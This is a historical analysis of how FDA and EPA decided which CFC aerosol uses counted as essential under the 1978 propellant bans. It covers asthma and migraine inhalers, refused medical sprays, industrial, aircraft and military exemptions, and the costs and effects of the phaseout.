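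Changing the gas was harder in an inhaler than in a hair spray, because the propellant carries the drug and affects where it lands. FDA cited a study, published after the 1978 rule, in which S. P. Newman and colleagues gave ten patients with obstructed airways inhalers containing radioactively labelled Teflon particles. Most of each dose landed in the mouth and throat, but more reached the lungs when the researchers raised the propellant's pressure. The study shows why a maker could not switch to another gas without testing the medicine again, but it tested pressure, so it cannot show that only a CFC would have worked.

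FDA listed contraceptive foam although it did not come in metered doses or treat the lungs. It probably did so because the propellant expands inside the liquid to make the foam, so a pump spray would have been a different product. According to FDA, no contraceptive foam on the American market contained a CFC by 1999.

Nasal steroids had the weakest case for an exemption among the inhaled drugs. When FDA proposed in 1999 to remove them from the list, it noted that they treat conditions that are not life-threatening and that pumps could deliver steroids to the nose. Under the 1978 test, however, the health benefit only had to be "substantial", so a drug did not have to save lives to qualify.

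The only challenge to the list as a whole seems to have come from the Michigan Department of Public Health, which petitioned FDA to ban drugs containing CFCs. Taken literally, the petition would have covered asthma inhalers. FDA replied only that the petition supported the action it was taking.

### Migraine inhalers and cell-fixing sprays

The two changes that FDA made to its proposed list show how it applied the test. A commenter asked FDA to list a metered-dose inhaler that delivered ergotamine tartrate, a drug that narrows blood vessels and that doctors used to stop migraine attacks.

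The commenter argued in detail that no other propellant was technically feasible for metered-dose drugs. The commenter had already submitted this information to FDA in response to the November 1976 notice, but the agency left ergotamine out of its May 1977 proposal. The preamble does not explain why.

The commenter's evidence on benefit was stronger. It submitted data showing that the inhaled drug acted as fast as the same dose injected into a muscle. It also pointed out that migraine often causes nausea, so a patient may be unable to swallow a tablet or keep it down. It said that the container held only 7 grams and had a metering valve, so it did not release a significant amount of CFC.

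FDA agreed that the inhaler gave migraine patients "a unique benefit" that they could not get from "other forms of self-medication". It compared the inhaler only with treatments that patients could take alone, presumably because a migraine can start anywhere and treatment at a clinic would come too late. If it had also counted treatments given by a doctor or nurse, the commenter's own data would have shown an alternative, since the injection was just as fast and contained no CFC. FDA did not discuss the 7-gram container in its reply.

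The spray FDA dropped from the list was a cytology fixative, which laboratories and doctors use to preserve cells on glass slides. Cells that dry out lose their shape, so a technician checking them for signs of cancer, as in a Pap test, may misread them. FDA had twice accepted this use as essential, exempting the sprays from the warning label in April 1977 and putting them on the proposed list in May.

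By March 1978 FDA had re-examined the fixative's exemption and decided against it. It found that the fixative worked equally well without a CFC, since staff could apply it with a pump bottle or a dropper. If the specimen was already in a laboratory, they could dip the slide in an alcohol fixative. FDA did not say why it had re-examined the exemption. A commenter had urged it to keep the exemption because the health benefits outweighed the risk to ozone. FDA did not weigh the two, because its test counted a health benefit only if it depended on the CFC, and this one did not. It promised to act quickly if someone submitted data showing that certain specimens needed the spray.

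The reversal also shows a weakness in how FDA drew up the proposed list. The pump bottles and droppers were not new in March 1978, so FDA had probably listed the fixative in 1977 because the test that used it was valuable, without examining closely enough whether the spray was necessary.

### What the refused requests lacked

FDA refused ten other products, apart from the anaesthetic atomizer and the menthol muscle spray that raised questions of definition:

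| Product | Case for exempting it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dry shampoo for bedridden and other patients | CFCs kept the starch evenly suspended, and nurses preferred it | Proof that other propellants or a pump would fail |
| Antiseptic lubricant for food machinery | More even and sanitary than spreading by hand | Evidence of a benefit that other applicators could not give |
| Powdered wound dressing | Only a CFC could propel it, and a spray reduced contamination | A record of other propellants tried, and proof that dose or particle size was critical |
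| Surgical scrub with hexachlorophene | The commenter restated the proposed rule | Any justification |
| Lidocaine spray for the gums and mouth | Other propellants and ointment were unsuitable | A reason not to use a swab or an injection |
| Benzoin spray to protect skin | The commenter sent the label | Any other data |
| Cortisone spray | It reached and cleared scalp lesions | A reason not to use a lotion or another propellant |
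| Silicone spray for surgical instruments | No other propellant met the maker's needs | A reason to spray the silicone at all |
| Hand lotion for dentists | The CFC was the only satisfactory nontoxic solvent | Properties that a cream did not have |
| Spray for checking how teeth meet | No other propellant was suitable | A reason not to use methods without a spray |

FDA's decision on silicone spray shows how broadly it read the word "alternatives". Two commenters wanted to keep using the spray to protect and lubricate surgical instruments, and FDA accepted that no other propellant might be available at the time. It still refused, because hospitals could apply silicone to instruments without spraying it. FDA rejected the dental products for the same reason. An alternative to the CFC could therefore be another propellant, a pump, or a different way of doing the job. This test was much stricter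 than one that considered only replacement propellants, since most substances sold as sprays can also be sold in bottles.

The maker of the dry shampoo supplied more support than most. It said that the density of its blend of CFC-11 and CFC-12 kept the starch particles evenly suspended after gentle shaking, and it submitted a 1971 survey in which registered nurses preferred the spray. It also argued that the loss of morale patients would suffer without the product, especially during a long hospital stay, justified the release of CFCs. FDA acknowledged that some patients might benefit. But the firm had not documented its claim that other systems could not keep the starch suspended, and both other propellants and manual pumps could deliver it. The survey added little support because nurses can prefer one product even when another is adequate.

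The manufacturer of the machinery lubricant sought an exemption on food safety grounds. It contrasted its spray with what it called the old-fashioned method of spreading lubricant by hand, and said it believed no satisfactory substitute existed. FDA agreed that the spray might be somewhat more convenient, but refused the exemption because the firm had sent no evidence for its belief and because pump sprays and metered liquid systems could also apply a sterile lubricant.

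The commenter on the wound powder conceded that it could come from an ordinary container but argued that a spray had advantages, including that nothing touched the powder before it reached the wound. FDA suggested a pump, with a preservative added to the formula to kill bacteria. It accepted that an aerosol might spread the powder more evenly, but nobody had shown that this affected healing. FDA did not test its suggested formula, and the rule did not require it to. A soluble antibiotic powder was added to the list in later years.

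The request for the lidocaine spray came closest to succeeding. The spray used lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to numb the gums and the lining of the mouth. The commenter explained why an ointment would not work and why other propellants were unsuitable, partly because they might be toxic when inhaled. FDA agreed that an aerosol for this purpose needed a metering valve, since without one the user could not control the dose and the patient might suffer serious side effects. But the commenter had not explained why an injection or a cotton swab would not work, and FDA left it free to petition again with those reasons.

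FDA's treatment of injections here seems inconsistent with its decision on ergotamine, which it exempted even though a fast injection was available. The difference is probably who gives the treatment. A dentist can numb a patient's gums with a needle or a swab, but someone with a migraine at home usually has neither a syringe nor the training to use one. FDA did not state this reason, and its test does not mention self-treatment.

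One commenter wanted FDA to drop the case-by-case approach for nonprescription medicines and treat a CFC propellant as essential in all of them. FDA understood this as a proposal to exempt any such medicine in which the propellant did more than make the product convenient. It objected that a maker would then not even have to show that no feasible alternative offered the same benefit.

Another commenter called the list inadequate because it left out a promising drug still in clinical testing, a CFC spray that numbed the windpipe before doctors inserted a breathing tube. The commenter planned to petition once it had the data. FDA agreed that the list might be incomplete and said it had included the petition procedure for that reason.

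### Small releases and convenience

Several refused applicants stressed how little CFC they used. The shampoo maker called the danger to the environment insignificant, and the wound powder's supporter called the release negligible. The dermatologist requesting the cortisone spray wrote that a prescription drug used so sparingly could not possibly alter the character of the atmosphere. The commenter on lidocaine calculated the amount released per patient. Each was probably right about how little its own product contributed, and in its replies in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, FDA did not dispute any of the amounts. It refused all four because alternatives existed or because the applicant had not ruled them out.

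A small release alone was therefore never enough for an exemption, either under the wording of the test or in practice. FDA did not explain why at length, but the reason follows from the size of the market. Americans bought billions of aerosol cans a year, and no single product accounted for much of the total. If a small release had been enough, the products targeted by the ban would have been exempted one by one. FDA's 1978 wording nevertheless mentioned only the release from a single use, not the total from many uses. In its 1999 proposal, FDA instead asked whether a product released "cumulatively significant amounts" of ozone-depleting chemicals.

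FDA also did not reject any application in 1978 because of a large CFC release. The test allowed a large release if the consequences of a refusal were bad enough, but FDA never had to decide whether they were, because the other requirements had already settled every case. The release requirement may have done some good by discouraging petitions for high-volume products, but the preamble contains no evidence of this.

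FDA never defined convenience. In practice, it compared the aerosol with the pump, lotion, dropper or swab that people could use instead. If the alternative would bring slower relief or fail to deliver the right amount of drug to the lungs, FDA counted the difference as a benefit of the aerosol. If the alternative would work about as well but take more effort or make more mess, FDA treated the difference as a matter of convenience. FDA therefore asked whether particle size was "critical" for the wound powder, and it was persuaded by evidence about speed for ergotamine but not by the nurses' preferences for the shampoo.

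FDA gave convenience some weight. One commenter complained that the ban ignored consumers' right to free choice and the cost to people who would find no acceptable substitute. In reply, FDA gave $228 million as a crude measure of what consumers were willing to pay for CFC aerosols, and expected the loss to shrink as substitutes improved. But, as in its reply on the suggested tax, it gave more weight to the risk that buyers imposed on everyone else. When other commenters mentioned the inconvenience of alternatives, FDA said this was small compared with the risk from continued emissions.

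The line between need and convenience was least clear for asthma inhalers, though hardly anyone disputed their exemption. Nebulizers and atomizers also turn liquid medicine into a mist that a patient can breathe, and they need no CFC. In 1995 FDA described the MDI as simpler, more convenient and more acceptable to patients than these devices, which were bulky and needed cleaning. This convenience has medical value, because an asthma attack can start on a bus or at school, when a bulkier device may be at home. FDA was right to count it, although on a strict reading of "technically feasible" someone could have argued that bronchodilators failed the test. The 1978 test did not specify when ease of use becomes a health benefit, so the agency had to judge this product by product.

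### Approved applications and clinical trials

FDA attached two further conditions to the exemptions. To keep poorly tested drugs from using them, it required every drug on the list to also have an approved new drug application (NDA), the file of evidence on which FDA approves a drug for sale. The second condition was meant to keep promising drugs from being lost.

FDA required approval as well as listing because it could not judge whether a product's benefit was essential before it knew that the product worked. It told the maker of the menthol muscle spray to apply for approval first and, if that succeeded, to petition for essential status. FDA would review the application and the petition as quickly as possible, but the spray could stay on the market only if both succeeded.

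Most of the exempted products already had an approved NDA. For the few nonprescription products that did not, FDA accepted abbreviated applications, which contained less evidence of safety and effectiveness than full ones. A commenter had asked for this, pointing out that makers of some older prescription drugs could file abbreviated applications and seeing no reason to require more for nonprescription drugs.

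Another commenter asked for a year and a half from publication of the rule to obtain final approval, because FDA had been slow with routine applications in the past. FDA refused because it had few applications to review, did not question the safety or effectiveness of the products, and had about six months between the June deadline and the ban on manufacturing. The exempted firms therefore depended on FDA to finish its reviews on time, since a listed inhaler whose application was still pending on 15 December 1978 would have become illegal to make as the rule was worded.

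The NDA condition later also served as a safety check on inhalers. In 1986 FDA issued a monograph for nonprescription medicines that open the airways, including inhalers containing epinephrine, or adrenaline. A monograph sets standard conditions under which firms can sell a type of nonprescription drug without individual approval. A commenter objected that MDIs were too complicated to design and manufacture without FDA checking each one. FDA disagreed, because its records showed no problems with the metering mechanism in these products between 1980 and 1984. But every epinephrine inhaler on the nonprescription market contained a CFC, so each still needed an approved application under section 2.125, the ozone rule, even though the monograph did not require one. In 1995, expecting inhalers without CFCs to arrive, FDA proposed removing inhalers from the monograph so that each new one would need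 approval.

Under the second condition, clinical trials of drugs could continue after December 1978 only with FDA's permission. The commenter who had persuaded FDA to allow such trials also wanted it to approve a use as essential based on early animal or human data, if the sponsor (the firm or researcher running the trial) later proved the product safe and effective. FDA accepted that some experimental drugs might need a CFC for more than convenience. It allowed new trials to begin and existing ones to continue, but it did not add the conditional approval to the rule.

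A sponsor who wanted to continue had to petition FDA. It had to describe the drug, explain why it used a CFC in place of another propellant or another form of the medicine, and state the benefit it hoped to demonstrate. This was easier than the test for selling a product, because the sponsor had to explain its hopes and did not yet have to prove them. But FDA said that it would not permit a trial if any of the following applied:

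- the CFC served only convenience;
- doctors could give the drug in another form;
- the use was the same as, or similar to, one that FDA had already found nonessential.

The exclusion of drugs that doctors could give in another form seems too broad. Ergotamine already came as a tablet and an injection, and it qualified because the inhaler worked better than the tablet for many patients and was easier to take than the injection. The exclusion could have kept a similar experimental drug out of the trial that would have shown those advantages. FDA may have intended to apply the exclusion only where the other form would work as well, but it did not write that down.

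The trial provision ultimately failed because sponsors could not get CFCs for their trials. By 1999, according to FDA, EPA's regulations did not let a sponsor obtain CFCs until FDA had put the proposed use on the essential-use list, but under the ordinary test a sponsor needed trial results to get that listing. No experimental drug had ever been listed, and FDA proposed a separate way to list uses for research alone.

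## EPA's exemptions for industry, aircraft, pesticides and defence

FDA's 1978 list consisted of medicines and one contraceptive. EPA's rule covered most other aerosol cans and exempted seven uses, nearly all of them in workplaces. The exemptions are listed in section 762.21 of the rule, a copy of which is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder. EPA explained its choices much less fully than FDA did. It devoted only a few paragraphs of the preamble to the exemptions and put its criteria, the products it had considered and the evidence on each in a separate support document, *Essential Use Determinations–Revised*. The rule makes the limits of each exemption clear, but readers have to infer most of the reasons.

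### The seven exempted uses

| Exempted use | Limits in the rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mercaptan stench warning devices | None stated | Warn miners of an emergency by smell |
| Mould-release agents | Moulds for making plastics and rubber-like materials | Stop the product sticking to the mould |
| Flying-insect sprays | Food-handling areas outside the home, except from total-release or metered-valve devices; space spraying of aircraft | Kill insects in the air |
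| Diamond-grit spray | None stated | Grind and polish hard materials |
| Cleaner-solvents, lubricants and coatings for electrical or electronic equipment | Nonconsumer articles only | Keep equipment working |
| Aircraft products | Articles necessary for safe maintenance and operation | Keep aircraft safe to fly |
| Military uses | Essential to military preparedness, as determined by EPA's Administrator and the Secretary of Defense | Not specified |

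When CPSC announced the joint proposal in May 1977, it named the mine device, the insect sprays and release agents for certain plastic moulds, but not the three broadest exemptions in the final rule, which were for electrical equipment, aircraft and the military.

Mercaptans are sulphur compounds with a powerful smell. Miners working beside loud machinery may not hear an alarm, so the operator releases a mercaptan into the mine's air supply, and anyone who smells it knows to leave or take shelter. Operators often set off the device because of a fire, so a flammable propellant would be a poor choice. The exemption does not mention mines, but EPA's reporting form lists the product as a mine warning device.

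EPA's exemptions for mould-release agents and diamond grit are harder to reconcile with FDA's decisions. Many release agents are silicones, which a worker can often wipe or brush onto a mould. FDA had refused to exempt silicone spray for surgical instruments because the silicone could be applied in those ways. The maker of a diamond spray would presumably have argued that the CFC kept the grit evenly suspended, as the maker of the dry shampoo had argued about starch. Factories may well have had better reasons, such as the danger of spraying a flammable gas onto a hot mould, but EPA did not state them in the rule.

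EPA worded the pesticide exemption most narrowly. A restaurant or food plant could use a CFC spray against flies, but a household could not. The restaurant also could not use a total-release device, which empties the whole can into a room at once, or a metered valve, usually found here in wall dispensers that spray at intervals. Both can release insecticide without anyone aiming it. Space spraying fills the air with fine droplets that hit insects in flight, and airlines use it in cabins to avoid carrying mosquitoes between countries. EPA probably granted the exemption because a pump usually makes larger droplets, which fall sooner, and a flammable propellant is dangerous in a closed cabin or near a stove.

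Flammability is also the likely reason for the entries on electrical equipment and aircraft. A spark from live equipment can ignite butane, while CFCs do not burn or conduct electricity, and they evaporate without leaving a film. In the preamble, however, EPA gave a more general reason, that most of the products in both categories were important for public safety and welfare.

### When a risk is unreasonable

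The authority for EPA's rule came from section 6 of TSCA. As Congress passed it in 1976, the section required EPA to act if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that making, processing, selling, using or disposing of a chemical presented "an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". Congress did not define "unreasonable", but it required EPA to consider four matters and publish a statement on them:

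- the chemical's effects on health, and how many people were exposed and how much;
- its effects on the environment, and the extent of exposure there;
- its benefits for various uses, and the availability of substitutes for those uses;
- the economic consequences of the rule, including its effects on small business and innovation.

EPA also had to choose the least burdensome requirements that would give adequate protection.

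Under this standard, the same quantity of gas can present an unreasonable risk in one product and a reasonable risk in another, because the products differ in their benefits and substitutes. A kilogram of CFC-12 destroys as much ozone when released from a can of furniture polish as from a can of aircraft cleaner. Consumers can replace the polish with a liquid or a can that uses another propellant, and they lose very little by switching. If aircraft mechanics have no safe replacement for the cleaner, however, banning it may do more harm than the ozone loss it would prevent.

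EPA found that emissions from "nonessential" aerosol products presented an unreasonable risk, but it made no such finding about the exempted uses. It listed the exemptions among its steps to reduce the rule's burden, along with postponing a decision on nonpropellant uses and delaying the manufacturing ban. Industrial users might have to change products or processes, but EPA thought the exemptions would prevent serious harm to production outside the CFC industry.

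Weighing the benefits of each product separately could have undone EPA's ban, just as exempting every small release would have undone FDA's. EPA avoided this by judging the nonessential aerosols as a group and then considering which products to exempt.

### EPA's criteria beside FDA's

EPA's preamble gives only a short version of its criteria. The Administrator had provided exemptions where there was "no alternative to a chlorofluorocarbon spray" and the use appeared essential. EPA evidently counted non-spray products as alternatives, since it had just listed several. Both agencies therefore considered whether people could do the job another way, but FDA's published test also had requirements on public benefit and the amount of chlorofluorocarbon released.

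The agencies differed most in how they treated missing evidence. FDA refused the wound powder and the food-machinery lubricant because their makers had not proved their case. EPA admitted that it lacked the information to separate essential from nonessential electrical and aircraft products, and it exempted both categories. A firm selling an ordinary nonconsumer lubricant for electrical equipment did not have to show that the product needed a CFC. The aircraft exemption was somewhat stricter because the article had to be "necessary", but EPA did not require anyone to apply for a ruling on that.

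The explanation is probably partly legal. Under TSCA, a court had to set aside a section 6 rule that lacked substantial evidence in the rulemaking record, so a thin record on aircraft products was a problem for EPA as well as for the manufacturers. Wrongly banning a lubricant was also riskier than wrongly exempting one, because a ban might cause an aircraft part or a hospital's electrical system to fail, while an exemption would release some extra CFC until EPA corrected the list. Caution made sense for these products, but the exemption gave their makers little reason to tell EPA that a substitute would work.

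EPA promised to re-evaluate all of its essential uses in the second phase of its CFC programme, and to examine the electrical and aircraft products in depth. FDA made no such commitment for its list. But EPA set no date for the review in the rule, and the exemptions would continue if the review never took place. EPA kept narrower exceptions for all three industrial groups (electrical, aircraft and mould-release products) in its 1993 ban, and reconsidered the exceptions to that ban in 2001, according to EPA's *The Nonessential Products Ban*.

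The exemptions, though broad, seem to have allowed little CFC use. In its 1993 rule, EPA estimated that the 1978 ban had cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95 percent. That leaves about 5 percent for all the exempted products, including medicines, and for pressurized products outside the definition of a propellant. *Reduction of CFC usage in US exempted and excluded aerosols*, a 1990 report from an EPA research laboratory, concluded that full replacement would have to wait for chemicals still under development, but that firms could reformulate some of the products in the meantime to use less CFC. These findings give some support to EPA's caution in 1978, but they also suggest that the exempted firms had not cut their use as far as they could.

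EPA was much stricter with pesticides. It wrote in the rule's preamble that "only a very few" pesticide uses received exemptions, and referred readers to the support document for the reasons. The rule does not name any applicant that EPA refused. The insect-spray exemption was limited and did not cover uses such as household fly sprays, garden sprays and unattended devices in restaurants. EPA's October 1978 press release listed "insecticides" among the exempt sprays without mentioning these limits, which could have misled shoppers into thinking that household insect sprays were exempt.

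### The same cleaner in a factory and a home

The exemption for electrical products depended on who the can was for. EPA defined a "nonconsumer article" as any article subject to TSCA that was not a "consumer product" under the Consumer Product Safety Act, which CPSC enforces. That act covers articles that firms make or distribute for sale to consumers or for consumers' personal use, whether in or around a home, in a school, in recreation or elsewhere. It excludes articles that firms do not customarily sell to consumers or make for them to use.

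Suppose a company fills cans with a spray for cleaning electrical contacts, using CFC-113 as the solvent and CFC-12 as the propellant. If it sells the cans through an industrial supplier to an electronics plant, the spray is exempt as a nonconsumer article for cleaning electronic equipment, and the company can keep filling the cans after 15 December 1978. It gives its CFC supplier a signed statement that it is buying the gas for a permitted propellant use, and reports the amount to EPA under the electrical category.

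If the company puts the same mixture in a can for hardware shops, with instructions for cleaning a television at home, the can is a consumer product. The exemption does not apply, so the company breaks EPA's rule by filling the can after the December deadline, even though the chemicals and the damage to ozone are the same. EPA did not explain the distinction in the preamble. A possible reason is that a factory may have to clean equipment it cannot easily shut down, whereas a householder can unplug the television or call a repairer. Excluding household sales also kept the exemption out of the part of the market where sales could have grown most.

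EPA's rule covered only the propellant, so the company could still use CFC-113 as the solvent in its household can if it replaced the CFC-12 with carbon dioxide.

The boundary also depended on the product's usual market rather than where it was used. A television repairer could apparently use a can sold only to the trade in a customer's living room. A can sold by an industrial supplier would not become a consumer product because one hobbyist bought it, but it would if the supplier began selling regularly to hobbyists.

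EPA would have had trouble detecting that change. Its rule did not cover the sale of finished aerosols, so it did not directly prohibit a shop from selling such a can. The company would have violated the rule by filling a consumer product with a CFC propellant. EPA had dropped a proposed requirement that fillers report the names of their customers. The company's annual report would show how many pounds of CFC went into electrical sprays, but not whether the cans went to factories or hobby shops.

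### Requests and reports

EPA received requests for exemptions while it was writing the rule and evaluated them in the support document. It held an informal public hearing on the proposal in August 1977. Part 762 has no equivalent of FDA's paragraph inviting petitions and does not specify what evidence a later applicant had to provide. A firm that missed the rulemaking could still use section 21 of TSCA, which lets anyone petition EPA to amend such a rule and gives the agency 90 days to grant or deny the petition. If EPA granted the petition, it still had to start a proceeding to change the rule. A firm whose product already fell within a listed category did not need to apply.

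EPA monitored the exemptions mainly through annual reports. Each filler had to submit a separate report for every plant and divide its CFC use, in pounds, among nine categories. Seven categories matched the exemptions. Another combined foods, drugs, cosmetics and devices, and the last was for any other use, which the filler had to explain.

The most senior official at the plant had to certify the report and send it by registered mail. For companies that made the gas, the chief executive had to sign. A company could mark its figures as confidential business information, and EPA could then release them only under its confidentiality procedures. EPA would have learned from the reports which exemptions used the most CFC, which would have helped in the promised review. But EPA did not ask whether a company had tried a substitute, so the reports could not show whether an exempted product still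 needed CFC.

### How the government decided military need

The EPA Administrator and the Secretary of Defense would determine which uses by the armed forces were "essential to the military preparedness of the United States", under a memorandum of understanding that EPA made public. According to the preamble, the Department of Defense could use only the products it needed to maintain that preparedness, and would switch to alternatives where they existed.

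Like the civilian standard, this one required that a use be important and have no alternative, but the two departments would apply it by agreement, without a public rulemaking for each product. The rule required both officials to make the determination, so the Defense Department could not exempt a spray on its own. EPA did not list approved military products in the rule, but its reporting form had a line for defence, so it would learn how much CFC fillers used for this purpose. Many military purchases may never have needed this procedure, because a cleaner for an air force plane, for example, could qualify under the aircraft exemption.

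Section 22 of TSCA already provided another route, under which EPA must waive a requirement of the act if the President requests the waiver and determines that it is necessary for national defence. Under EPA's arrangement, the President did not have to act on individual aerosol products, and EPA kept part of the decision.

The Defense Department sought similar flexibility nine years later for halons, bromine-containing gases used in fire extinguishers. Draft replies to Representative John Dingell, also in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, show that in April 1987 the department and EPA were discussing how a new ozone treaty might treat military supplies. They were considering ways to allow existing and future "mission critical" uses until suitable substitutes appeared. The department listed fire protection for ships, aircraft, tanks, computer centres and telephone exchanges. It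 did not want each site to go through a long permit process because it thought this would reduce military readiness.

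## The phaseout and later additions to the exemptions, 1978–1989

Before it issued the ban, FDA had to estimate what the phaseout would cost, and industry commenters disputed several parts of the estimate. FDA drew partly on a 1977 study by International Research and Technology Corporation, a contractor for EPA, FDA and CPSC. FDA's replies to the commenters and EPA's shorter forecast are in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I*.

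### Jobs, pumps and prices

A chemical manufacturer complained that FDA had not quantified the job losses and had paid too little attention to chemical producers and marketers. FDA pointed to its estimate of 1,700 lost jobs and replied that producers and marketers could turn to other products, whereas container makers depended more directly on CFC sprays. Two trade associations said that a longer phaseout would save jobs, especially if it let firms switch to hydrochlorofluorocarbons 22 and 142b. FDA agreed that more time would reduce the losses somewhat, but saw little point in calculating the benefits of propellants that firms could not yet use. The estimate of 1,700 is a gross loss that does not subtract the new jobs FDA expected in nonaerosol production, for which it gave no number.

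The two agencies disagreed about who would pay. FDA thought that marketers would bear most of the cost. EPA expected significant effects on CFC makers and fillers, but thought that marketers could switch to other products without significant cost. They probably disagreed because FDA counted the sales that marketers would lose, partly from a shortage of substitutes, while EPA considered what it would cost marketers to change products.

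The finger pump was the scarcest substitute. Two commenters warned that pump makers, who made about 300 million a year, could not meet demand by April 1979. FDA agreed that pumps might be short at first, and suggested that manufacturers sell refills so that one pump could serve two or three bottles of hair spray. It also reasoned that if CFC sales had already fallen by 40 percent, the shortage might reduce sales by up to 40 percent less than forecast, but admitted that it lacked full knowledge of the latest data and could not be certain.

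A rough calculation suggests that the shortage was manageable. If CFCs propelled a fifth of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans sold each year, as EPA estimated in March 1978, the phaseout affected fewer than 500 million cans. Pump makers thought they could double their output each year, adding 300 million pumps in the first year and 600 million more in the second. Many of the products did not need a pump, because their makers could switch to butane or propane, or sell them as sticks or liquids. Commenters who supported the ban also pointed out that nobody had reported shortages of nonaerosol products in shops, although sales of CFC propellants had already fallen sharply.

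FDA expected consumer prices to fall slightly because the substitutes cost less. A chemical manufacturer suggested that companies would instead hold prices steady, or even raise them, to recover conversion costs. FDA answered that so many firms sold cosmetics that any company raising its prices would lose customers to the others. It added that if firms did keep the savings, consumers would lose what industry gained, and the total cost would be about the same. FDA expected CFC makers to try to recover their losses by charging their nonaerosol customers more. EPA also thought households would save money, because CFC products cost more per application than the alternatives.

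It is hard to tell whether prices did fall. US inflation exceeded 10 percent in both 1979 and 1980, and a steep rise in oil prices affected the cost of hydrocarbon propellants. Comparing shelf prices before and after April 1979 would therefore show little about the ban's effect.

### Delay, free choice and a tax

Manufacturers argued that a delay of a year or more would do no more damage than the agencies had already assumed. The agencies had based their estimates of harm on CFC production in 1973 and 1975, and propellant sales had since dropped by 40 percent. FDA replied that the estimate of ozone loss had roughly doubled in the meantime, which more than offset the fall in American emissions.

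FDA's own figures supported its position. Propellants accounted for about half of American CFC production in 1975, so a 40 percent fall in propellant sales reduced the total by about a fifth. If the whole world had cut its releases by a fifth, NASA's lowest estimate of ozone loss would have fallen from 10.8 percent to about 8.6 percent, still above the 7 percent that the National Academy of Sciences had projected. But the manufacturers' argument could still support a short delay, because FDA was comparing the eventual losses from many decades of continued releases, not the loss from one more year.

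FDA estimated that losing their "right to free choice" would cost consumers $228 million, roughly a dollar for each American. It weighed that loss against a substantial interest in protecting the free choice of people who did not want the risk. Some supporters of the ban made the same point more angrily, writing that children and future generations would bear most of the harm.

FDA also relied on that argument when it rejected a federal tax on CFC aerosols. A tax raises the price of each can, so buyers who care little about the CFC switch to something else, while the rest pay more and keep spraying. The total released therefore depends on how much buyers value the product. EPA's cost comparison gives some support to FDA's doubt that a tax would cut sales enough, since people were still buying CFC sprays that cost more to use.

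FDA's principle that the people willing to pay should not set everyone's risk is a stronger argument against a small, fixed tax than against one Congress could raise until emissions fell far enough. A tax by weight would also have separated many of the essential uses from the others without a list. At a dollar per pound of CFC, a hair spray with 200 grams of the gas would have cost 44 cents more, and the 7-gram migraine inhaler less than 2 cents more. Patients would hardly have noticed, and FDA would not have had to judge whether their need was real. But anyone rich enough could have kept buying hair spray, and the tax would have gone to the Treasury rather than to the people who developed skin cancer.

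Congress eventually taxed CFCs through its 1989 budget act. The excise tax took effect on 1 January 1990, with a rate that rose each year and exemptions for exports and recycling. In 1993 EPA credited the tax with giving industry another reason to stop using CFCs and with encouraging a market for alternatives. Its effects don't show how the 1978 proposal would have worked, however, because hair spray makers had already given up CFCs and the tax operated alongside limits on production.

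### How far CFC use fell

The main figures for the fall measure different things, and none is precise:

| Figure | Who gave it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Propellant sales down 40 percent over two to three years, before the ban | Manufacturers, to FDA | They were arguing for delay, so they had reason to put the fall high |
| CFC share of aerosol products down from half to a fifth in five years | EPA, March 1978 | An estimate that counts products, not weight of gas |
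| CFC use in aerosols down about 95 percent | EPA, 1993 | A rounded figure that includes the fall before the ban |
| Total CFC use above pre-1974 levels by 1985 | EPA, 1993 | A broad comparison that covers all uses |

EPA credited the 1978 ban with the whole 95 percent fall in use, which is too generous. If use had already fallen 40 percent from its mid-1970s level when the rules came out, the ban could account for at most about 55 of the 95 percentage points. Some of that later decline would probably have happened without a ban, because hydrocarbons were cheaper and many shoppers had turned against CFCs. But a voluntary decline was unlikely to go as far, since some marketers still preferred a nonflammable gas with a fine spray.

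Most products that stayed in aerosol cans switched to hydrocarbon propellants. The 5 percent of CFC aerosol use that remained equaled about 2.5 percent of all US CFC use in the mid-1970s. A figure in tonnes would have to come from the annual reports that fillers sent to EPA. The last of these reports came in 1982, and after that no one routinely tracked which exemptions were growing.

The 95 percent fall is also the best evidence that firms obeyed the rules. Firms had little incentive to cheat because the legal propellant cost less. Cheating was also risky, since a hair spray filler that wanted CFC-12 would have had to sign a false statement for one of only five American producers. These conditions probably did more for compliance than inspections could have, and they would not exist for a chemical without a cheap substitute.

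CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents, which the ban did not cover, grew enough to cancel the reduction in propellant use, and by 1985 American consumption exceeded its pre-1974 level. The country then accounted for 29 percent of world consumption. Since the ban and the earlier decline had removed nearly half of the old total, the uses outside the ban must have roughly doubled. Their growth was nearly twenty times the amount released under the exemptions, so the decision to regulate only propellants affected the ozone layer far more than the decision to exempt inhalers. FDA and EPA had promised rules on nonpropellant uses, but EPA did not limit overall CFC production until it carried out the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals.

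### The uses FDA added

FDA's essential-use list roughly tripled in length after March 1978. All the additions were drugs:

| Added use | When | Probable case for a spray |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone acetate for the rectum | By the mid-1980s | Foam stays in place better than liquid |
| Soluble powder of three antibiotics for the skin | By the mid-1980s | Sterile powder, with nothing added, reaches a wound untouched |
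| Anaesthetics for mucous membranes, applied through a cannula (a thin tube) | By the mid-1980s | Reaches places that a swab cannot |
| Metered-dose nitroglycerin for the mouth | Mid-1980s | Rapid relief of angina, chest pain from the heart |
| Cromolyn inhaler | Mid-1980s | Measured dose that prevents asthma attacks |
| Ipratropium inhaler | Mid-1980s | Opens the airways differently from adrenergic drugs |
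| Atropine inhaler | About 1990 | Treats poisoning by nerve agents |
| Nedocromil inhaler | Early 1990s | Prevents asthma attacks |
| Ipratropium and albuterol in one inhaler | April 1996 | Combines two ways of opening the airways |
| Sterile talc for the chest cavity | 1996 | Coats the lining around a lung to stop fluid returning |

The dates for the 1980s are approximate. FDA's 1999 proposal lists hydrocortisone, the antibiotic powder and nitroglycerin as the sixth, seventh and ninth entries, so they follow the original five in that order. The other dates are based on when FDA approved the first products, because a firm needed both an approved application and a listed use before it could sell a product.

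The antibiotic powder is the clearest case of FDA exempting a use similar to one it had refused. In 1978 FDA turned down a powdered wound dressing, partly because the maker could use a pump if it added a preservative. The later exemption covers only powder "without excipients", meaning inactive ingredients such as preservatives. The petitioner probably showed that such ingredients would harm the product or the wound, which would have answered FDA's suggestion of a pump with a preservative.

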